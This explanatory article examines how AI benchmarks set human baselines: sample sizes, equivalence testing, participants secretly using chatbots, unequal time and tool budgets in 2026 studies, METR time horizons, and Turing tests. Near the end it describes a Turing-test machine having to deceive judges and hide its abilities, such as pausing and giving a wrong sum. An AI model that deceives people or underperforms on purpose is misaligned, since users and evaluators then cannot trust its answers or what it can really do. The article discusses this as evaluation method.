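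Researchers can also report a percentile, the percentage of the reference group that a system outscores. The invented model beats four people out of five, or 80%, but with so few people the 95% interval for that share runs from roughly 38% to 96%. Percentiles account for how widely scores vary. An eight-point lead over the mean is large if everyone scores between 68 and 72, but small if scores range from 30 to 100. However, a percentile does not show whether anyone did well. On a very hard test, a model could reach the 99th percentile with 12% of its answers right.

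### "No significant difference" is not equality

Suppose a model scores 2 points higher than people on average, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from −8 to 12. The difference is not statistically significant, because the interval includes zero. But the model could still be 8 points worse than people or 12 points better.

To show that two scores are equivalent, researchers must decide in advance how large a difference would matter, say 5 points, and then show that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin. An interval from −2 to 4 would pass, and so would one from 1 to 4, even though the second difference is statistically significant. Without such a margin, researchers are more likely to find "no difference" between people and a machine if they test very few people.

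*PICon* (2026), which tests whether AI systems playing a character give consistent answers in an interview, made a related mistake with its human baseline. The researchers recruited 63 people in five waves, stopping when a new wave no longer changed the averages significantly. But they compared each enlarged group with the group before it, so the last comparison was between 63 people and 53 of the same people. Groups that overlap this much rarely differ significantly, and the statistical test assumes no overlap. The averages may have settled, but a confidence interval around each average would have been better evidence. The researchers also used snowball sampling, in which participants recruit others, and they acknowledge that the group leaned towards Koreans. Recruiting more people this way would not necessarily correct that.

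### How common human baselines are

Most language-model benchmarks have no human baseline. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. The review examined construct validity, which is how well a test score supports claims about the ability the test is supposed to measure. It counted 146 benchmarks with a human baseline and 305 without. These counts add up to slightly more than 445, but either total gives a share of about a third with a baseline. Only 16% used a statistical test or an uncertainty estimate to compare results.

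The review recorded whether a human baseline existed but did not assess its quality. It also left out benchmarks that companies published without going through a conference. A benchmark that only ranks models against each other does not need human data, so the lack of it is not a flaw in every one of the 305. It becomes a problem when someone uses such a benchmark to claim that a model has surpassed people.

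Bean and colleagues also found that only 17.1% of the benchmarks included any randomly chosen questions. They give the example of reusing a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The exam's writers will have picked numbers that are easy to work with, so the scores don't predict how a model handles awkward ones. People who do well on such an exam might also struggle with awkward numbers, so the human baseline has the same limitation.

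Reporting is also incomplete in studies where people judge AI-written text instead of taking a test. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) read 284 such papers in full for *Illusions of the Gold Standard*. Only around half included the guidelines the judges followed, and very few had calculated in advance how many judgements they needed.

### When the answer key is the human data

Some benchmarks use people only to produce the answer key. Annotators label each item, the majority label becomes the correct answer, and the other labels are discarded. Ying and colleagues object to this for subjective questions. One item in their study asked how supportive the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" was. The benchmark's answer was "unsupportive", but people rated the remark 69 on average, on a scale where 100 meant definitely supportive.

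With an answer key of this kind, a higher score can mean that a model judges less like a person. For example, a model that agreed with the key of the whole supportiveness test 90% of the time would score twice the human 45%, but its judgments of supportiveness would probably be less human than those of a model with a lower score.

Ying and colleagues also asked people how confident they were. Many confidently gave ratings in the middle of the scale, so a middling rating did not necessarily mean the person was unsure. On some items about irony, people gathered at both ends of the scale, with high confidence. Averaging those answers gives a middling value that almost nobody chose, and a model that always gave middling answers would match it. The researchers therefore want benchmarks to compare the full spread of human answers with that of a model's answers.

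That takes more data than they collected. Their 2,685 responses covered 270 items, or about ten people per item. If ten people split evenly, the true share on either side could be anywhere from about a quarter to three quarters. The responses are enough to show that many official answers are doubtful, but not to measure precisely how opinion divides on any one item.

They also object to claims that a test measures "human-like" abilities when no human data were collected. A common example is the Sally-Anne test, a version of the false-belief test. Sally puts an object somewhere and leaves, Anne moves it, and the child has to say where Sally will look for it. Some researchers took success on such tests as a sign that language models had developed theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think and want. But psychologists designed the test to detect one milestone in children's development,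 and one review found 220 different tasks and measures of theory of mind. Models have probably also read about Sally and Anne in training.

Ying and colleagues recommend starting with an explicit theory of the ability being tested. The theory should list the ability's parts and predict how answers should change when the experimenter adds or removes information. They would also keep items on which people disagree, as long as the disagreement comes from the situation described and not from bad wording. Their advice applies to tests of how closely a system resembles people, not to tests of skills such as theorem proving, where matching the human error rate is not the goal.

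### A profile across ten faculties

The Google DeepMind proposal by Burnell and colleagues sets out in advance whom to test and how to report the result. It divides thinking into ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions such as planning, problem solving and social cognition. The protocol has three steps:

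1. Test the AI system on many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should vary in format and difficulty, stay private so that they do not enter training data, and pass an independent check.
2. Give the same tasks to a large sample of people under matched conditions, including the same tools.
3. For each faculty, calculate the percentage of people whom the system outscores.

The result is a profile instead of a single total, so a high score for memory cannot offset a low one for learning. Burnell and colleagues say that a system below the human median on any faculty would probably struggle with some real tasks. They describe a system above the median on all ten faculties as matching at least half the people in the sample.

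The second description needs careful reading, because the system may outscore a different half of the sample on each faculty. It is also harder to meet than it seems. If people's scores on the ten faculties were unrelated, only about one person in 1,000 would be above the median on all of them (½¹⁰ = 1/1,024). People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so the real share would be larger, but most people would still fail. A system could therefore miss this standard and still have a better profile than most individuals.

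The highest level in the proposal is the 99th percentile on every faculty, and estimating that percentile requires a very large sample. A random sample of 100 people has a 37% chance of including nobody from the top 1% of the population (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). Burnell and colleagues chose the 99th percentile over the best score in the sample because the uncertainty of a maximum is hard to estimate, and they accept that even a good sample will miss some of the human range.

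The proposed sample is demographically representative of adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a high-school diploma. The stated reason is that many real tasks draw on knowledge that people develop fully only as adults, often through schooling. This restriction is sensible for questions about work, but it leaves out every adult who did not finish secondary school. If those adults would score lower on average, excluding them raises the median and makes the system look worse than it would against all adults. The proposal also does not specify which country's adults the sample should represent.

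The same sample is too easy to beat on specialist knowledge. The memory faculty includes medical and legal knowledge, which most adults have little of. A system could reach the 99th percentile of the general public and still score lower on legal knowledge than almost any lawyer. Burnell and colleagues say that their profile cannot replace testing a system on the job it is meant to do. The reference group for such a test should be people who do that job.

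The rule that people get the same built-in tools as the AI system has a similar difficulty, because the same tool can help one more than the other. A participant who cannot program gains nothing from software that runs code, while a model may use it on every question. Some AI systems can also use other AI systems. If participants could too, the human baseline would partly measure AI, as it did in *AppSci-Bench*.

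The solution is to test people and the system both with and without the tools. Scores without tools give better evidence about a faculty such as memory or reasoning, while scores with tools show what each can get done. If the developer does not let anyone switch the tools off, only the comparison with tools is possible, and its result does not measure memory or reasoning alone.

### Reporting a baseline, or the lack of one

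For some questions a sample of the general public would be of little use. *STREAM (ChemBio)* covers tests of whether a model has abilities that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It holds that human experts are often the most informative reference group, but "expert" can mean many things, so it specifies what a developer's report must say about them:

| | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
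|---|---|---|
| People | Number and qualifications | How they were recruited, and any likely bias |
| Results | Suitable summary statistics | Uncertainty, the reason for choosing those statistics, and differences from the AI test |
| Conditions | Time allowed and resources available | Motivation, typical time spent per question, and any problems |

The details matter in an invented report from the standard, where 15 experts average 62%, with a 95% interval from 51.7% to 72.3%. The microbiologists among them average 71.2% on questions about modifying pathogens but 58.3% on questions about delivering them. A model that scored 65% on both topics would therefore outscore the microbiologists only on delivery.

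*STREAM (ChemBio)* grades the report, not the experiment, so a developer could get full credit for honestly describing a weak baseline, though readers would at least be able to see that it was weak. An expert baseline shows the extent of a model's knowledge, but not whether the model could let a beginner do what previously took an expert, which is one of the main worries. To measure how much a model helps beginners, researchers have to test them with and without it. The standard treats that as a separate kind of study.

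Under the standard, a developer without a human baseline must explain why and offer another way to interpret the score. Acceptable reasons include cost, legal obstacles and the fact that earlier models already far exceed experts on the task. For example, a panel of specialists might agree beforehand which scores would be worrying. The developer of a less capable model can compare it with a leading one, but the standard warns that the level that seems normal may keep rising if everyone compares new models with other models.

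Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability*, argue for having no human baseline. Their benchmark, MBABench-2.0, has 101 tasks in which an agent builds a financial spreadsheet from scratch. An agent passes a task if its spreadsheet gives the correct answer to every question and breaks only a few of more than 100 rules of good practice. The best agent passes 16% of the tasks.

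They give three reasons for not testing people. First, quality standards at work depend on what the job requires, not on how many people meet them. Second, a human pass rate would vary with the modellers' experience, the time they had and whether a colleague reviewed their work, and there is no standard choice for any of these. Third, a reliable figure would need several qualified people for each task, and some tasks would take an estimated 33 hours.

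The first reason is a good one for a firm that wants to know whether it can use the spreadsheets as they are. The cost is also a serious obstacle. The argument from arbitrary choices is weaker, because researchers could state their choices or report two baselines, such as one person's first draft and a reviewed version. Poeltl and colleagues already make one of these choices by assuming a modeller with at least three years of experience when they estimate how long each task would take.

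Without human data, the 16% shows that agents usually fail to meet this standard, but not that professionals would do better. The researchers argue that the standard is attainable because their model solutions, adjusted where necessary, satisfy every rule the AI judge applies, and because agents sometimes pass. They are probably right, but their evidence doesn't show how often a competent person would meet the standard at the first attempt. The benchmark's other measure, a weighted score for the rules satisfied, can also mislead without a reference point, because handing back the starting file unchanged would generally score around 50%.

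### Children and AI systems in the same arena

Even a shared test leaves room for differences in preparation. *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (2022) compared 52 children aged six to ten with 30 AI systems from a 2019 competition. Both moved around a simulated 3D arena looking for food, in 40 tasks adapted mostly from research on animals. Some tasks required a detour around a barrier, and others required remembering where food had gone out of sight. The arena was the same for both groups, but much else differed:

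| | Children | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Two-minute video, then unlimited tutorial rounds | Training in a practice arena, with details kept secret |
| Learning during the test | Yes, from one level to the next | No |
| Time per task | Twice as long | Standard limit |
| Own speed | Shown on a display | Supplied as numbers |
| Setting | At home, without a researcher | Computer simulation |

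Five adults in a pilot study failed several tasks under the AI systems' time limit, apparently because they were still learning the controls, so the researchers gave the children twice as long. This was a reasonable way to try to make the conditions equivalent, but nobody tested whether doubling was the right amount. The researchers also say that neither group had extensive training on the specific problems, which is hard to check for the AI systems because their developers did not disclose how they trained them.

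The children earned 61% of the available points on average and the AI systems 34%. Selection affected both averages. Only 59 of the 107 children who provided any data finished all 40 tasks, and those who gave up may have been less able or less patient. The researchers then removed children and AI systems that did badly on the four easiest tasks, which excluded 7 of the 59 children but 24 of the 54 remaining AI systems. This raised the AI average much more than it would have if the AI systems had failed those tasks as rarely as the children did.

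The researchers found no statistically significant difference between children and AI systems on the two easiest of the ten levels, and concluded that the AI systems performed "at the human level" in basic navigation. But they had not set a margin for equivalence, so this result does not establish that the two groups performed similarly.

The two best AI systems had almost the same total score, and both were at the 22nd percentile of the children, but they succeeded at different tasks. Two tasks tested whether a player would wait for a larger reward, and each system solved the one that the other failed. The percentile doesn't show this difference, which also makes the researchers doubt that either system had a general ability to wait.

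The children's scores partly measured their skill at video games. They fell loosely into two groups by performance, and group membership was related to experience with joystick games but not to age. Most children also failed tasks that required moving a tool to get food, although babies of about 42 weeks can pull in an object with a string. The game had no pulling action, and the tool was too large to see all at once. An AI system that beat the children on these tasks would not necessarily understand tools better than a baby does.

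These AI systems are now very old, so their scores do not show what current ones can do. The children's results are still useful as a human baseline, as long as anyone who reuses them also reports the extra time and the practice.

### Participants who use AI

Researchers now have to check that their human data came from humans. Many recruit through websites that pay people to take part in studies, and a participant at home can easily ask a chatbot a question.

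The best current evidence comes from Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 people who worked on Prolific, a site widely used to recruit study participants, and matched them with records of 712,930 completed studies. ChatGPT had helped with 1% of these submissions. About 68% of the people had used it at least once, but the 5% who used it most accounted for 64% of the cases.

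AI use by survey participants may be much more common on some recruitment sites than on others. In surveys with 250 participants, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, found signs of AI use in under 10% of responses on Prolific and over 80% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. They inferred this from the responses and did not observe it directly. *An Investigation on How AI-Generated Responses Affect Software Engineering Surveys* (2025) also relied on inference, using suspicious patterns and an AI detector to identify 49 apparently AI-generated responses in two Prolific surveys. Such methods can miss participants who use AI carefully and wrongly flag participants who didn't use it.

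How much AI answers distort a human baseline depends on their share and their quality. Suppose people would score 70% unaided and a chatbot scores 95%. If 1% of the answers come from the chatbot, the human average rises by only a quarter of a point. If 10% do, it rises to 72.5%, and if 80% do, it rises to 90%. On a visual test where AI does badly, the average would fall instead. A baseline that uses the best person's score is especially vulnerable, since one participant with a chatbot can set it. AI answers also make the human results look more like the models' results, which makes any comparison of errors or of the spread of answers unreliable.

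The 1% figure may be too low for benchmark baselines. It averages over all kinds of studies, including opinion surveys, and about half of the assisted submissions involved knowledge or reasoning, which is what most benchmarks test. Sehgal and colleagues also found more AI use in studies that were longer or paid more, which is a problem because researchers use good pay to get people to try hard. The study tracked only ChatGPT, so it could have missed other AI help, since about three quarters of its participants used other AI services more than once a month. On the other hand, it included only weekly ChatGPT users, who probably get more AI help than the average worker.

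Existing safeguards do little to stop participants from using AI. Participants were paid for 99.6% of the assisted submissions, including all 60 decided cases in which the instructions had clearly banned AI. Prolific's optional detector checks only open-ended answers, but about half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers. Sehgal and colleagues recommend tracking each worker across many studies, since a few people cause most of the problem. Xu and Malkin recommend recording keystrokes and adding questions designed to catch AI, but their own countermeasures reduced AI use without necessarily improving the data. Supervised in-person testing would prevent most AI use, but the sample would be smaller and more local.

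## Professional tasks and contests: time, tools and attempts

A person may answer a benchmark question in a few minutes, but fixing a large program, editing a film or running a series of experiments can take days. On tasks this long, people and AI systems use time, money and outside help so differently that equalizing one usually leaves the others unequal.

### Counting the resources

Suppose a person and an AI agent each have eight hours for a task. The person will usually produce one answer. The agent may finish in ten minutes and stop, or its operator may run twenty copies for the full eight hours. The time limit is the same in each case, but the amount of computing, the cost and the number of attempts differ. Experienced people also know things about a project that the task description leaves out, such as which part of a program tends to break.

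*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared AI models with human experts at planning machine-learning experiments. Both got 40 hours on one GPU, the kind of chip researchers use to train AI models, and at most 120 hours of elapsed time. The median model run lasted 48 hours, and the median expert worked for 67. An expert's run cost $9,123 on average, including salary, while a run of the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, cost $282. For the price of one expert run, the researchers could have run the model 32 times and kept the best result. If they had equalised spending instead of GPU time, the models would have had a much larger advantage.

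Jaffe and Sherburn allowed one experiment at a time. They point out that a longer run gives more rounds of learning from results, while more machines only give more experiments per round. Ten agents or ten people working for an hour are therefore not equivalent to one working for ten hours.

Comparisons between AI systems and people can easily overlook the human help that the AI systems received. In *AgentDS Technical Report*, Luo, Du and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with teams in a data science contest and made minimal repairs to some models' code where necessary. Such repairs may take a programmer only minutes, but without them a model might have had nothing to submit.

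Results from different studies can't be compared unless each study fully reports how it got them. Synopsys, a company that sells chip-design software, reported that AI had made one part of the design process up to 50 times faster, and its competitors have also published gains. Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, objects that the companies chose different tasks, baselines, amounts of engineering effort and standards for accepting the result, so nobody can rank these figures or multiply them together.

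### Repeated attempts

If a system succeeds with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, it fails all k tries with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a system has a 30% chance of success on each of five independent tries, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. The chance that all five succeed is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. A researcher could thus truthfully report 83%, 30% or 0.2% for the same system, depending on whether one success is enough, every try counts equally or every try must succeed. A person who succeeds half the time looks worse than this system if the system gets five tries and the person gets one, but the person would reach 97% with five independent tries.

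Repeated tries at a task are often far from independent. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed third, its average success rate would be 50%, and the formula for independent tries would give a 97% chance of at least one success in five tries. The actual figure would be about 66%, because extra tries do not help with the tasks on which it always fails.

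The 83% figure also applies only if someone can tell which try succeeded. This is easy if a computer can check the answer, as with a formal mathematical proof. But a client who receives five versions of a film has to watch them all and may pick the wrong one.

Choosing the best of several people has the same effect as giving one person several tries. Jaffe and Sherburn compared the best expert attempt on each task with the average of six runs per model. They had 24 expert attempts for eight tasks, or three per task on average. If a model were exactly as good as the experts, the best of three experts would still beat a single run of the model three times out of four.

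*AppSci-Bench* applies the opposite rule to AI systems. Its main measure takes the lowest score among three separately built agents on each test item, which rewards reliability. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 34.9% on this measure. The researchers compared it with people using its average over successful builds, which was about 54%.

### Three human baselines from 2026

Cao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticVBench*, tested agents on 100 video-editing tasks, and also had people do some of them. Their human baseline, that of Jaffe and Sherburn and that of *AppSci-Bench* differ in almost every condition:

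| | Jaffe and Sherburn | *AppSci-Bench* | Cao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| People per task | At least two experts | Two | Three editors, on a subset of tasks |
| AI help for people | For coding only | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | No AI agents |
| Time limit for AI | 120 hours | Three hours | 30 minutes |
| Human score | Best attempt | Both attempts shown | Median |
| AI score | Average of six runs | Average of three successful builds | Average of three runs |

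**Planning experiments.** In the study by Jaffe and Sherburn, the person or model under test decided which experiments to run, and a separate coding agent carried them out. The agent was always Claude Opus 4.8, and nobody told it whether a person or a model was giving the instructions, which kept programming skill out of the comparison. The human experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and each was paid to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field beforehand. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results.

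The main measure compares the GPU time experts and models need to reach the same score. If the best expert needs 40 hours and a model needs 20, the model has a compute multiplier of 2. Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.30, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra also had multipliers above 1, but their intervals included 1, which would mean no difference. Opus 5.5 had a much smaller lead in final scores, where its improvement over a deliberately weak solution was 1.14 times that of the experts.

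The researchers compared the best experts with average model runs, so luck does not easily explain why Opus 5.5 came out ahead. But the intervals treat the experts' results as fixed, so they do not show how much the answer might change with 24 other experts. The experts also had to learn an unusual way of working. An automatic monitor rejected 5.6 experiments per expert run, mostly because the descriptions were too vague, compared with 0.5 per Opus 5.5 run. The experts' rejection rate fell by 69% between the first and last ten GPU hours, which suggests that they were still getting used to the procedure. Rejected experiments used no GPU time, so they did not directly lower the experts' scores.

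This baseline suits a comparison of judgement in choosing experiments, because both sides have the same chip and the same programmer. The best model chose better experiments than the experts on these small problems with quick, clear scoring. The study doesn't show how well experts would do if they could also plan with AI, as many now would at work. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop was not statistically significant, and no experts tried this version, so people might have lost just as much.

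**Building agents for a business.** People in *AppSci-Bench* also had an AI coding assistant, so the benchmark compares a person working with AI to AI working alone. Over the seven tasks, the better of the two human attempts at each task averaged 66%, all human attempts averaged 58%, and the agent averaged 54%. The choice of human score again matters, because the agent trailed the better attempt on six tasks but the average of the two attempts on only four.

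The people seem to have done better partly because they asked more questions. The simulated business user reveals many requirements only when asked, and people discovered 83% of them, compared with 59% for Opus 4.8. People kept going back to the user with questions as they built, usually more than 20 times, while the agent tended to ask its questions before building.

People had a soft limit of four hours, but the agent probably wasn't short of time, since half of Opus 4.8's builds took under 14 minutes. The difference in software is more serious, because people worked in Claude Code, a commercial coding tool, while the agent ran in the researchers' own harness. The newer Claude Opus 5 scored 59.1% in Claude Code and 44.7% in that harness, although it used about twice as many tokens in Claude Code. Some of the human lead could therefore come from a better harness.

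**Editing video.** Cao and colleagues recruited their editors from university film programmes. The editors used ordinary editing software, got the same footage and instructions as the agents, and were graded with the same programs and rubrics. In matching shots to a storyboard, the editors scored 0.81 and the best agent 0.38. In cutting a long video down to a short one, such as a trailer, the editors scored 0.95 and the best agent 0.30.

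This baseline uses the median score of three editors per task, which gives a reasonable picture of how trained editors do with their normal tools. But the agents had to stop after 30 minutes, while the tasks take people from half an hour to a week. In 83% of the failures on the shortening tasks, the agent lost track of long material, typically using up its budget transcribing or inspecting the footage before assembling anything. A longer limit might well have helped, but nobody tested one.

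A rubric applied equally to AI agents and people may still not measure good editing. The highest-scoring agent run on the shortening tasks produced a narrated one-minute recap of a short film without looking at any of the frames. It wrote the narration from the client's brief and took clips from fixed points in the film. An editor would be unlikely to work that way, and a client who knew might not accept the result.

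### Human time as a measure of difficulty

METR uses people in another way, to measure how long a task is. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method:

1. Pay skilled professionals to attempt each task, usually in the same computer environment as the AI agents, and record how long they take.
2. Average the times of the successful attempts. The method uses the geometric mean, which multiplies the n times together and takes the nth root, so that one very slow attempt has less influence.
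3. Run each AI agent on every task several times and record how often it succeeds.
4. Fit a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the human time. The human time at which the curve passes through 50% is the agent's time horizon.

For a task that takes people time t, and an agent with horizon h, the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and β is 1, the agent succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks, half of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

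*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) notes that the calculation ignores how long the AI takes, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for two hours. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

The current version of the test set, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. People with an average of about five years of relevant experience made about four attempts at each task. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks, so the method no longer works well for agents that can handle several days' work.

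Counting only successful attempts makes tasks look shorter than they are, because the average leaves out people who might have needed much longer. In HCAST, the source of many of the tasks, 61% of human attempts succeeded and only 110 of 189 tasks had any successful attempts, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). METR estimates the length of some tasks in other ways when it has no reliable human time for them.

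Kwa and colleagues also calculated a time horizon for the people who attempted the tasks. It was about an hour and a half, although they had paid people for up to eight hours per task. OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, had a longer horizon of 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues think the human figure is artificially low, because their payment scheme gave people a reason to guess quickly or give up and move on to a task where they expected to earn more. Taken at face value, the figure would have made o3 look better than people because of how the people were paid.

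### Newcomers and maintainers

The people METR hires are usually new to the project they work on. To see how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues took five real issues from one of their own software projects and compared hired professionals with the project's maintainers, the people who look after its code. The newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long. One bug took a maintainer 5 minutes and a newcomer 81, and both solutions were perfect. Another issue took a maintainer 20 minutes, while a newcomer spent 113 minutes on a solution that still needed changes.

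Three AI models, all now very old, did about as well on these issues as METR's curves predicted from the newcomers' times, and worse than they predicted from the maintainers' times. If the ratio between newcomers' and maintainers' times held in general, a two-hour horizon would correspond to 7 to 24 minutes of a maintainer's work. Five issues from one project are too few to support a conversion rate, but the difference is large enough to change what a time horizon means. METR advises reading a two-hour task as one that a new employee or freelancer could finish in two hours.

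METR's times are probably too short for newcomers, because counting only successes leaves out the slowest attempts. They are probably also too long for people who already know the project, and collecting more attempts by newcomers would not correct this.

The measured speed of AI progress can depend on whose times are used as the human baseline. If maintainers were always ten times faster, using their times would divide every horizon by ten without changing the growth rate, but the ratio may depend on the task. SWE-bench Verified, a set of software issues, includes estimates of how long each would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. Kwa and colleagues found that these estimates were especially low for the easiest issues, compared with the times of the people they hired. Horizons based on the estimates doubled about every 70 days, while the doubling time on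 METR's own tasks was 143 days for models from 2024. The two sets contain different tasks, so the human times may not explain the whole difference.

Researchers can give people and AI systems the same equipment more easily than the same knowledge of a project. In a later study of software tasks, METR (2025) gave agents the code as it stood before the original fix, in a working environment, so that they could start immediately, as a maintainer would. It could not give them a maintainer's years of experience with the code. A written guide to the project would supply some of that knowledge, and giving the same guide to hired professionals would show how much of the maintainers' speed comes from what it contains.

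Few other tests would allow this kind of analysis. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) checked about fifteen well-known agent benchmarks and found that only GAIA clearly reports human completion times for each level of difficulty. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) warns that a horizon for mathematical programming puzzles depends on the chosen human baseline.

### Doctors without their references

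In the diagnosis study by Nori and colleagues, the ban on outside sources affected doctors and models differently. A language model has learned from a great deal of medical writing in training, while a general doctor faced with a rare disease relies on reference works and colleagues. The ban took away much of what the doctors would normally know or could quickly find out, but left the model's knowledge in place.

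The model far outperformed the doctors even with a single plain prompt, so repeated attempts explain little of its lead. The study is therefore good evidence that the AI could diagnose difficult published cases much better than general doctors working from memory.

It is poor evidence about how many more patients a hospital would diagnose correctly. The hospital's doctors would look things up or refer a puzzling patient to a specialist, and most of its patients would have more common illnesses. To find out, researchers could let all the doctors keep their usual resources and randomly choose which of them also get the AI. This trial would have the random assignment that a comparison between people and machines lacks, but it would measure how much the AI helps doctors, not which of the two is better.

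### A contest with ten days on one side and ten minutes on the other

The contest that Luo and colleagues studied took place in October 2025. Its 17 challenges asked for predictions in six industries, such as which insurance claims were fraudulent, and the organisers designed them so that standard methods would do badly without knowledge of the industry. The two sides worked under very different conditions:

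| | Teams | AI systems alone |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 29 teams, 80 people | Five models and three coding tools |
| Time | Ten days for everything | One prompt, or ten minutes, per challenge |
| Submissions | Up to 100 per challenge | One for models, the best within ten minutes for tools |
| AI | Any tools available at the time | Mostly newer models |

The best AI system, a coding tool called MorphMind, would have placed ninth. Claude Code would have placed tenth, and GPT-5.5, given a single prompt per challenge, would have placed eleventh. Luo and colleagues conclude that human expertise remains essential, and that people working with AI do better than either alone.

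The contest can't support the claim about people alone, because every team was free to use AI. The difference in time weakens the claim about AI alone. The teams had ten days, about 85 times as long as the AI's ten minutes for each of 17 challenges, and each team had several members. More effort seemed to help the AI. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.391 with single prompts and 0.458 in Claude Code, where it could run its programs and revise them, but nobody knows how it would have done with a day per challenge.

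On the other hand, the scoring made the AI systems look better against the typical team. Teams earned points for their rank on each challenge and none for challenges they did not enter. A team that won every challenge in one industry and skipped the other five would score 1/6 (0.167), above the median team's 0.156. Many teams must have skipped many challenges or done badly, while the AI systems attempted everything. Placing above the median is therefore weak evidence that an AI system's individual solutions were better than a typical team's.

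The result supports only the narrower claim that the leading teams, with ten days and AI tools, beat AI systems that had ten minutes or less per challenge. The AI systems' ranks are impressive for so little time, and the teams' lead might shrink or disappear if the AI systems had longer.

### Equal conditions or normal ones

Researchers who want to compare ability have a good reason to give both sides the same information, tools, time and number of attempts, because then these can't explain a difference in the results. But a hospital or a software company wants to know what will happen if it adopts the AI, and it has no reason to take away its employees' references or limit an agent to one attempt. For that purpose, each side should work as it normally would, and the comparison should include all the time, money and other resources each side uses.

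Some comparisons serve neither aim well. Giving people ten days and an agent ten minutes is unequal, and it is also unrealistic, because someone with ten days would let the agent keep working if more time improved its work. The 30-minute limit in the video study has the same problem on the longer tasks. Keeping experiments affordable is a good reason for such limits, but they make a low AI score hard to interpret.

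The full cost of using an AI system includes the time people spend checking its work. Suppose an agent succeeds on 30% of tries at $3 each, and a professional who earns $60 an hour needs 20 minutes to check each result. Each try costs $23 including the check. If tries are independent, a success takes 3.3 tries on average, so each accepted result costs about $77. A professional who could do the job in an hour would cost $60. If a computer could check the results for free, the agent's cost per accepted result would fall to $10. Whether the agent is worth using here depends more on the checking than on its price or success rate. For hardware design, Wang proposes measuring the time until a responsible reviewer can accept a change, instead of the time until the AI produces one.

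Researchers can serve both aims better by reporting scores at several budgets. Jaffe and Sherburn plotted scores against both GPU time and money, so their experiment is useful to readers who care about cost as well as those who care about judgement. On the four tasks for which they show separate cost curves, Opus 5.5 consistently did better than the best expert for less money. At least on those tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn's conclusion that it was ahead therefore doesn't depend on their decision to equalise GPU time.

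Testing people under normal conditions has its own problems, because they decide how to work. Wang cites a randomised experiment in which experienced developers worked more slowly when they used AI tools from early 2025, a result that may not hold for current tools. METR ran a larger follow-up with 57 developers in late 2025, but says the developers were selective about which tasks they submitted and reported their time unreliably. Developers who like working with AI might, for instance, hold back the tasks they least want to do without it. The study would then be left with the tasks on which AI helps least, and would underestimate AI's value.

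## Turing tests, where judges meet people and machines together

In a Turing test, a judge questions a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart, so the machine's result also depends on the judge's skill and the person's behaviour. In most professional comparisons, people and AI systems work separately and a grader scores what they produce.

### Turing's game and its human baseline

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) first describes a game for three people. An interrogator sends typed questions to a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would "decide wrongly as often" as when the man played.

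This question has a human baseline built into it, because the machine's rate of fooling interrogators can only be interpreted alongside the man's. A machine that fools them in 30% of games has done as well as a man who fools them in 30%, but worse than one who fools them in 45%.

Turing also predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questions. As *Who are you?* (2026) points out, this was a prediction, not the criterion for passing. Researchers have still used the implied 30% error rate as a pass mark. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) did so, but also proposed the stricter standard that judges should take the machine for human as often as they take real people for human.

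In most modern versions, the person and the machine both try to convince the judge that they are human. Their tasks are still unequal because the machine has to deceive while the person can be honest. Turing accepted that the odds might be weighted too heavily against the machine, since a man pretending to be a machine would give himself away by slow and inaccurate arithmetic. To pass, a machine has to hide strengths such as fast, accurate arithmetic. One of Turing's sample answers to an addition problem comes after a pause of about 30 seconds and is off by 100.

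### One partner or two

In the two-party form, the judge talks to one partner and says whether it was a person or a machine. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) used this form with five-minute conversations. Judges took GPT-4 for human 54% of the time, real people 67%, and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, 22%.

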